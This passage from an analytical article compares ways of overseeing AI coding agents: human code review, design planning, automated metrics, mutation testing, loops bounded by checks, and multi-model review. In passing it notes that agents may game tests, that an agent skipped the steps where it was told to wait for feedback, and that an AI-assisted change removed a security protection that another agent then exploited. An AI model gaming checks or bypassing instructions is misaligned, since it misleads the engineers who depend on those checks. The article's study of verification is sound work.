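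Amazon sells Kiro and has been urging its own engineers to use AI, so it has reason to play down AI's role in the outages. The deleted phrase suggests that somebody close to the incidents thought AI had contributed, but early explanations of an outage are often wrong, and Amazon hasn't published the technical findings that would show whether it did. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they stopped reviewing code. That would be relevant to Horthy's argument if it were connected to the outages, but nobody has publicly made that connection.

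### Which conditions seem to matter

The cases differ in almost every way that might affect the result:

| Case | Age of the codebase | Checks on the code | What people did | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's factory | Under seven months | Hidden scenarios run against imitation services | Wrote specifications and scenarios | Potentially high, since it built security software |
| OpenAI's product | Five months | Tests, strict design rules and agents that operated the product | Set the design, the priorities and the rules for cleaning up | Low, with mostly internal users |
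| Sentry's Junior | Not stated | Automated tests | Requested the change and glanced at the result | Low for the change described |
| Bun port | Several years | The old program's behaviour | Supervised the agents | High, since other people's programs run on it |
| Amazon's shopping site | Many years | Not published | Made changes, in at least one case on an AI tool's advice | Very high |

The companies that succeeded all checked the code in ways that agents couldn't easily cheat. StrongDM's agents couldn't see the scenarios used to test their code. OpenAI's agents had to get their changes past fixed rules about the design, and Bun's had to match an existing program. This fits Osmani's proposal to let an agent work unattended only if a check on its work is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. He would keep a person involved wherever a mistake would do serious damage and only a person could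 spot it.

People also strongly influenced the successful projects, even when they didn't read the code. HumanLayer's staff wrote specifications and read plans too, but Horthy has never described anything like OpenAI's layers or its constant repairs, and by one of his accounts the team left questionable code in on purpose. The difference in upkeep may explain more of the difference in results than review does. This is only a plausible guess, since the companies also had different products, models and budgets.

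The effect of a codebase's age is harder to assess. The two products that agents built from scratch were less than a year old when their makers described them, so neither tests Horthy's warning about large, established systems. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that old code is harder for agents because it has less documentation and they struggle to find what they need. Bun was an established program, but its agents were reproducing what it already did. None of these cases shows agents successfully extending an old system, such as a ten-year-old payment system.

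Good engineering habits may not prevent these problems, either. Faros found the same rise in bugs and incidents at companies that were well run before they adopted AI. This contradicts a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, which concluded that strong foundations offer some protection. Faros argues that its records are more reliable than developers' opinions. Its finding doesn't rule out that checks designed for agents would help, since practices that work well for human teams may do little to stop an agent from gaming a test.

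The reports are also a biased sample, because companies can advertise a working factory but usually have a reason to keep quiet about a ruined codebase. Unusually, Horthy described his own failure, but he also had a product to sell.

None of these companies has published month-by-month figures for how many tokens and attempts a typical change needed, how often a change broke something that already worked, or how long people took to fix faults that the agents couldn't. None has compared a team that lets agents work unattended with a similar team that reads its code. OpenAI's team is well placed to provide the token and attempt counts, because agents did all its coding and it has at least 1,500 merged changes in one repository. If later changes took no more tokens or attempts than earlier ones of similar size, Horthy would have to explain why.

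## What does Horthy propose instead, and is there evidence that it works?

Horthy wants people to settle the design before an agent writes any code, and then read every line it writes. He thinks a team can work two to three times as fast this way and still understand its own product. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and advocates of rival remedies also rely mostly on theirs.

### One feature, from mock-up to merge

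In his June talk, Horthy described four rounds of decisions, each more detailed than the last. Suppose the online shop from the sales-tax example wants to let support staff refund one item from a larger order.

1. **Product behaviour.** The team agrees on what problem it is solving and what users should see. HumanLayer has agents build mock-ups as web pages and, where it can, names a measure of success. For the shop, that might be cutting the time a refund takes from ten minutes to two.
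2. **System architecture.** The team agrees on how the parts of the system fit together, what data they store and what they can expect from one another. It decides that every refund gets its own record, and that the payment service must refuse to pay the same refund twice.
3. **Program design.** The team agrees on the types (the kinds of data the code handles), the method signatures (what each function takes in and returns) and which functions call which. It writes down that `create_refund` must call the existing `calculate_tax` function and give it the date of purchase.
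4. **Vertical slices.** The team divides the work into pieces that each run from the screen to the database. The first slice refunds one full-price item using a test payment account. Later slices add discounts and the monthly accounts.

Horthy thinks most people skip program design because they assume the model can manage once the architecture is right. Skipping it is risky because an agent building the refund feature could follow the architecture exactly and still duplicate the tax calculation inside `create_refund`, or apply today's tax rate to a purchase from last year.

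The slices also keep models from planning horizontally, which Horthy says they tend to do. For the shop, a horizontal plan would mean changing the whole database, then all the server code, then all the screens. Nobody could try a refund until the end, so a wrong assumption in the database might go unnoticed until everything else depended on it.

After this planning, a reviewer mostly has to check whether the code follows decisions the team has already made. Without those decisions, the reviewer has to work out the design from the finished code, and any objection means rewriting it. Horthy says that even a pull request needing 20% rework burdens both its author and its reviewer, and that teams overwhelmed by pull requests really have too many bad ones. Dan Lines of LinearB, which sells engineering analytics, told Dev Interrupted that companies with less mature agent practices merge only 37%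 of the pull requests that agents create on their own. That figure fits Horthy's argument but doesn't show that planning would raise it.

### When planning is worth the time

Horthy's claim that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review is an estimate. He told Heavybit that he spends about ten minutes on each level of detail, aiming for an 80% chance of getting it right. Without corrections along the way, three such levels would all be right only 51% of the time. His process therefore depends on later steps, including reading the code, to catch earlier mistakes.

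Half an hour of planning is also too much for many changes. If a bad design adds two hours of work, planning saves time overall only if it prevents one in more than a quarter of cases. Horthy sends small changes straight to the agent, and he is happy to correct the colour of a button afterwards. He also skips planning when he knows that part of the code, has seen the model make similar changes, and knows there is a good example near where the new code will go. In those cases he expects to redo at most 5% to 10% of the work.

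Horthy's target of working two to three times as fast is hard to reach by speeding up coding alone. He gave Heavybit the example of a two-day feature in which coding takes three or four hours and meetings, planning, review and testing take the rest. If an agent cuts four hours of coding to 20 minutes, the feature takes 12 hours and 20 minutes instead of 16 hours, which is only 1.3 times as fast. To double its speed, the team would also have to cut the other 12 hours to under eight. Horthy hopes to do this by having AI gather the information for planning and by making review easier, but he has published no timings.

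PostHog, which sells product analytics, objects that this process still has people do the thinking and hand the agent a finished specification. It argues that agents would design better if they could see how customers use the product and what they complain about. This seems compatible with Horthy's first step, since an agent with the shop's support records could help decide which refunds to handle first. PostHog also has a commercial interest in its argument. Its agents write about 70% of its pull requests, and people skim at least 80% of those.

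### What went wrong with Research, Plan, Implement

HumanLayer arrived at this process after problems with an earlier one. Horthy (2025) described the earlier process in *No Vibes Allowed*, a November talk. It has three phases. The agent first researches how the existing code works, then writes a plan with file names, code snippets and tests. After a person reviews the plan, the agent carries it out. Each phase passes a short document to a fresh session, because agents do worse as a conversation gets longer. With Claude Code, Horthy noticed this once the conversation filled about 40% of the available space.

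A mistake in the research can misdirect everything that follows. Horthy and his collaborators tried to remove Hadoop, an older system for processing large amounts of data, from Parquet Java, a library for a widely used data format. The attempt failed but showed them where the pitfalls were, and they went back to a whiteboard to think the problem through themselves. Horthy concluded that AI amplifies the thinking people have done and can't replace it.

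He also said that his three-person team had become two to three times as productive after eight hard weeks of changing how it worked. But by his later accounts, HumanLayer began replacing nearly all of its product the same month he said this, so the figure probably includes a lot of code that the company was about to throw away.

Other teams got uneven results. According to The Humans in the Loop's *Making AI Agents Mainstream with Dexter Horthy*, engineers who had put time into learning the method did very well, but their colleagues often didn't. Skilled users turned a request into neutral questions about the code, such as where it calculates tax. Others pasted in the whole request, which revealed what they wanted to build, so the model produced opinions about how to build it instead of the facts they needed about the existing code.

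The planning prompt also caused trouble. It had more than 85 instructions, including steps where the agent was supposed to offer design options and wait for feedback. For about half of users, the agent skipped those steps and produced a finished plan. Adding a line that asked the agent to work back and forth with the user, starting with its open questions, fixed this. Horthy found it embarrassing to have to remind professional engineers to say those "magic words".

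He blames a limit on how many instructions a model can follow reliably, which he puts at 150 to 200. The prompt contained well under that number, so his explanation holds only if instructions from the harness and its tools used up much of the remaining capacity.

The method's main promise was that people could read a short plan and skip the code. Horthy now says he was wrong about this. A 1,000-line plan tended to produce about 1,000 lines of code, so reading the plan saved no time, and the code didn't always follow it. HumanLayer split the method into seven steps with fewer than 40 instructions each. People now discuss a design document of about 200 lines and a two-page outline before the agent starts coding, and they read the code afterwards.

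These fixes are sensible, but the company changed the prompts, documents and reviewing together, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Horthy's advice also changes often, and he joked to Heavybit that he would be back in three months after deciding he was wrong about everything.

### Martin's alternative: measure the code

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming manual *Clean Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In an April 2026 post reproduced in Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)*, he argued that people should stop reviewing AI-written code line by line and instead measure its complexity, module sizes, dependencies between modules and test coverage. He also recommended mutation testing, in which software introduces small faults, such as changing a plus sign to a minus in a tax calculation, and checks whether the tests detect them.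 If the tests detect 90 of 100 faults, the score is 90%.

By July, Martin's position had started a public argument. In *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, Kindel (2026) describes one camp insisting on reading every line and another calling reading code a bad practice. Kindel, a programmer since 1981, sided with Martin on this point but argued with both camps. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin's comparison with a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Martin said that programmers don't read a compiler's output, and that he had learned to trust, "within limits, the output of a properly constrained AI".

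The comparison with compilers leaves out what matters most to Horthy, which is that the next agent has to change the code an earlier agent wrote. Programmers don't edit a compiler's output. They change the source and compile it again, so the output's design never makes later changes harder.

Martin's own routine involves a lot of checking. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, quotes posts from August in which Martin described a loop where agents look for faults in the running program, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit finds. Martin said reading the code would slow this down, but he advised people to read the audits very carefully, especially the parts about unfinished work. He estimated that he was five times as productive overall, although agents did small tasks 10 to 20 times as fast as he could. On those figures, the checks and other overheads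 use up at least half of the gain.

Horthy's experience with refactoring helps explain his sceptical reply to Martin that month about AI review and linting. He told Heavybit that he had asked Fable to reorganise 5,000 lines of his company's ugliest interface code and remove bad patterns he specified. It did roughly what he wanted but introduced other patterns that he thought made the code worse.

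Martin's best argument is that better tests would catch the broken behaviour that caused most of the damage in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Mutation testing is a much weaker check on design. The shop's code could contain four copies of the tax calculation, each with perfect tests, and still score 100%. A rule against duplicate code might find the copies, but somebody has to think of a rule for each kind of mistake.

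Rules can also leave room for judgment. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes a setup in which the agent may slightly raise a limit on complexity or length if it judges refactoring unnecessary or impossible. The warning returns if the code exceeds the new limit. A person can review the exceptions without reading everything else.

Reading code isn't a reliable safeguard either. Goldsmith describes a change that GitHub's Copilot Autofix helped write for the data company Snowflake in June 2026. The change removed an automated script's protection against malicious input. Five days later, an agent run by the security company Wiz exploited the hole and got access to internal Snowflake projects. Goldsmith assumes that a person had approved the change, and shows that a short script could have blocked it. He sells agent set-ups of this kind,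 but his example is a good one, because software can easily spot a deleted protection that a tired reviewer could easily miss.

Others want people to read code selectively. Willison (2026) argues that reading every line has never been the best way to check a change. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, would still have people review code, but mainly where automatic checks break down or maintainability involves a trade-off. This sounds right, although a team has to know its code fairly well to find those places.

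### Loops with a goal that software can check

Geoffrey Huntley, who devised the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, thinks agents can do much more on their own if something outside them determines when they have finished. He and Ian Livingstone defended loops at the World's Fair against Horthy and Greg Pstrucha. In *The Great Loops Debate*, Howe, Horthy and colleagues (2026) agreed on more than the debate format suggested.

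Huntley relies on what he calls backpressure, meaning a change can't go through until it satisfies fixed rules, much like those OpenAI's team used to protect its design. He also favours programming languages with strict types, which rule out many mistakes before the program runs.

Pstrucha argued informally that errors build up over the rounds of a loop. If each round has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting through 10 rounds without an error is 60%, and for 20 rounds it is 36%. This assumes that the rounds are independent and that no later round repairs an earlier mistake. If checks caught four out of five errors, the chance of 20 clean rounds would rise to 82%. The calculation is therefore also a good argument for Huntley's checks.

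Horthy accepted unattended loops for mechanical work with a clear specification and good tests, such as moving a program to another language. Pstrucha said his team spends about $5 per pull request on automated security checks, which have found real problems that human reviewers missed. He also lets agents build throwaway prototypes. If he likes one, he writes down what the team wants and starts again more carefully.

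They disagreed about whether a loop can decide what to build and how to design it. Huntley is testing this with Loom, an experimental project to build large software platforms with agents. According to a conversation Horthy recalled, Loom would need better programming languages or much better models to succeed. Both sides acknowledged that even the leading AI labs hadn't solved the whole problem. Audience members voted on which side had changed their minds. The vote looked close, but the stage lights were too bright for anyone to count the hands, and nobody established a winner.

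### Several models reviewing the same change

*Using AI to write better code more slowly*, published by the programmer Nolan Lawson in May 2026, recommends using agents to improve code without trying to go faster. Lawson has Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's Bugbot search a pull request separately for bugs and rank them by severity. The main agent waits until all three have finished, so that the first answer doesn't influence it. It then checks their findings and writes a report. Lawson has an agent fix the serious bugs, with his guidance on the right solution, and repeats the review until none are left.

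In his experience, the reviewers find a lot of bugs and almost never report false ones, but he has published no counts. Using different models probably helps, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Martin noticed that an agent's first audit of a task often finds something to fix, but a second audit by the same model almost always passes. That could mean the first audit caught everything, or that the model can't detect what it missed.

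Horthy would probably object that models trained in similar ways will overlook the same design faults, however many of them a team uses. Lawson partly avoids this by telling the reviewers to look for duplication and needless complexity as well as bugs. He also stays closely involved. He urges programmers to question the agent until they understand the whole change, and he abandons a pull request if the review shows that its basic approach is wrong. The method doesn't make his work faster, and he often ends up fixing older bugs that the reviewers find. It is a good addition to human review, but it offers little evidence that teams can do without human review.

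### What a fair comparison would need

Neither Horthy nor his opponents in these arguments cite a controlled comparison of human-reviewed and unattended development. SlopCodeBench tested a plan-first prompt, which made the initial code tidier but usually didn't stop the decay. That is only weak evidence about human review, because no person took part in the planning or read the result. Horthy told Heavybit that he advises HumanLayer's customers to count pull requests, but that count would be little help in judging his approach, because a team can merge more pull requests every month while its code gets harder to change.

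A proper experiment would have to separate the two halves of his advice:

| | Nobody reads the code | An engineer reads every line |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreed design** | Group A | Group B |
| **Design agreed first** | Group C | Group D |

Horthy recommends the approach in group D. HumanLayer's failed experiment was closest to group C, since people wrote specifications and read plans. Comparing D with C would show what reading adds, and with B, what planning adds. Every group would need the same model, starting code and strict automatic checks, or the experiment would be unfair to Martin and Huntley. Researchers would assign teams to the groups at random and reveal the requirements one at a time, over perhaps 200 changes.

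At the end, engineers and agents who had never seen the code would make the same new changes to it, without knowing which group had produced it. The time they took and the mistakes they made would show how maintainable the code was. The original teams would also have to repair a fault planted by the researchers, because knowing the code may make reviewers faster even if its design is no better. The researchers would then have to compare any time saved with the hours spent on planning and reading.

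With ten codebases in each group, and one engineer working on each for three months, this would take ten years of engineering time. At an illustrative $200,000 a year, that would cost $2 million, and newer models would be released before the study finished. A cheaper start would be to run SlopCodeBench with an engineer reviewing the code after each checkpoint. At an hour per review, the 196 checkpoints would take one person about five weeks. This would test whether a human reader notices the faults that agents leave, though it couldn't show what happens over months.
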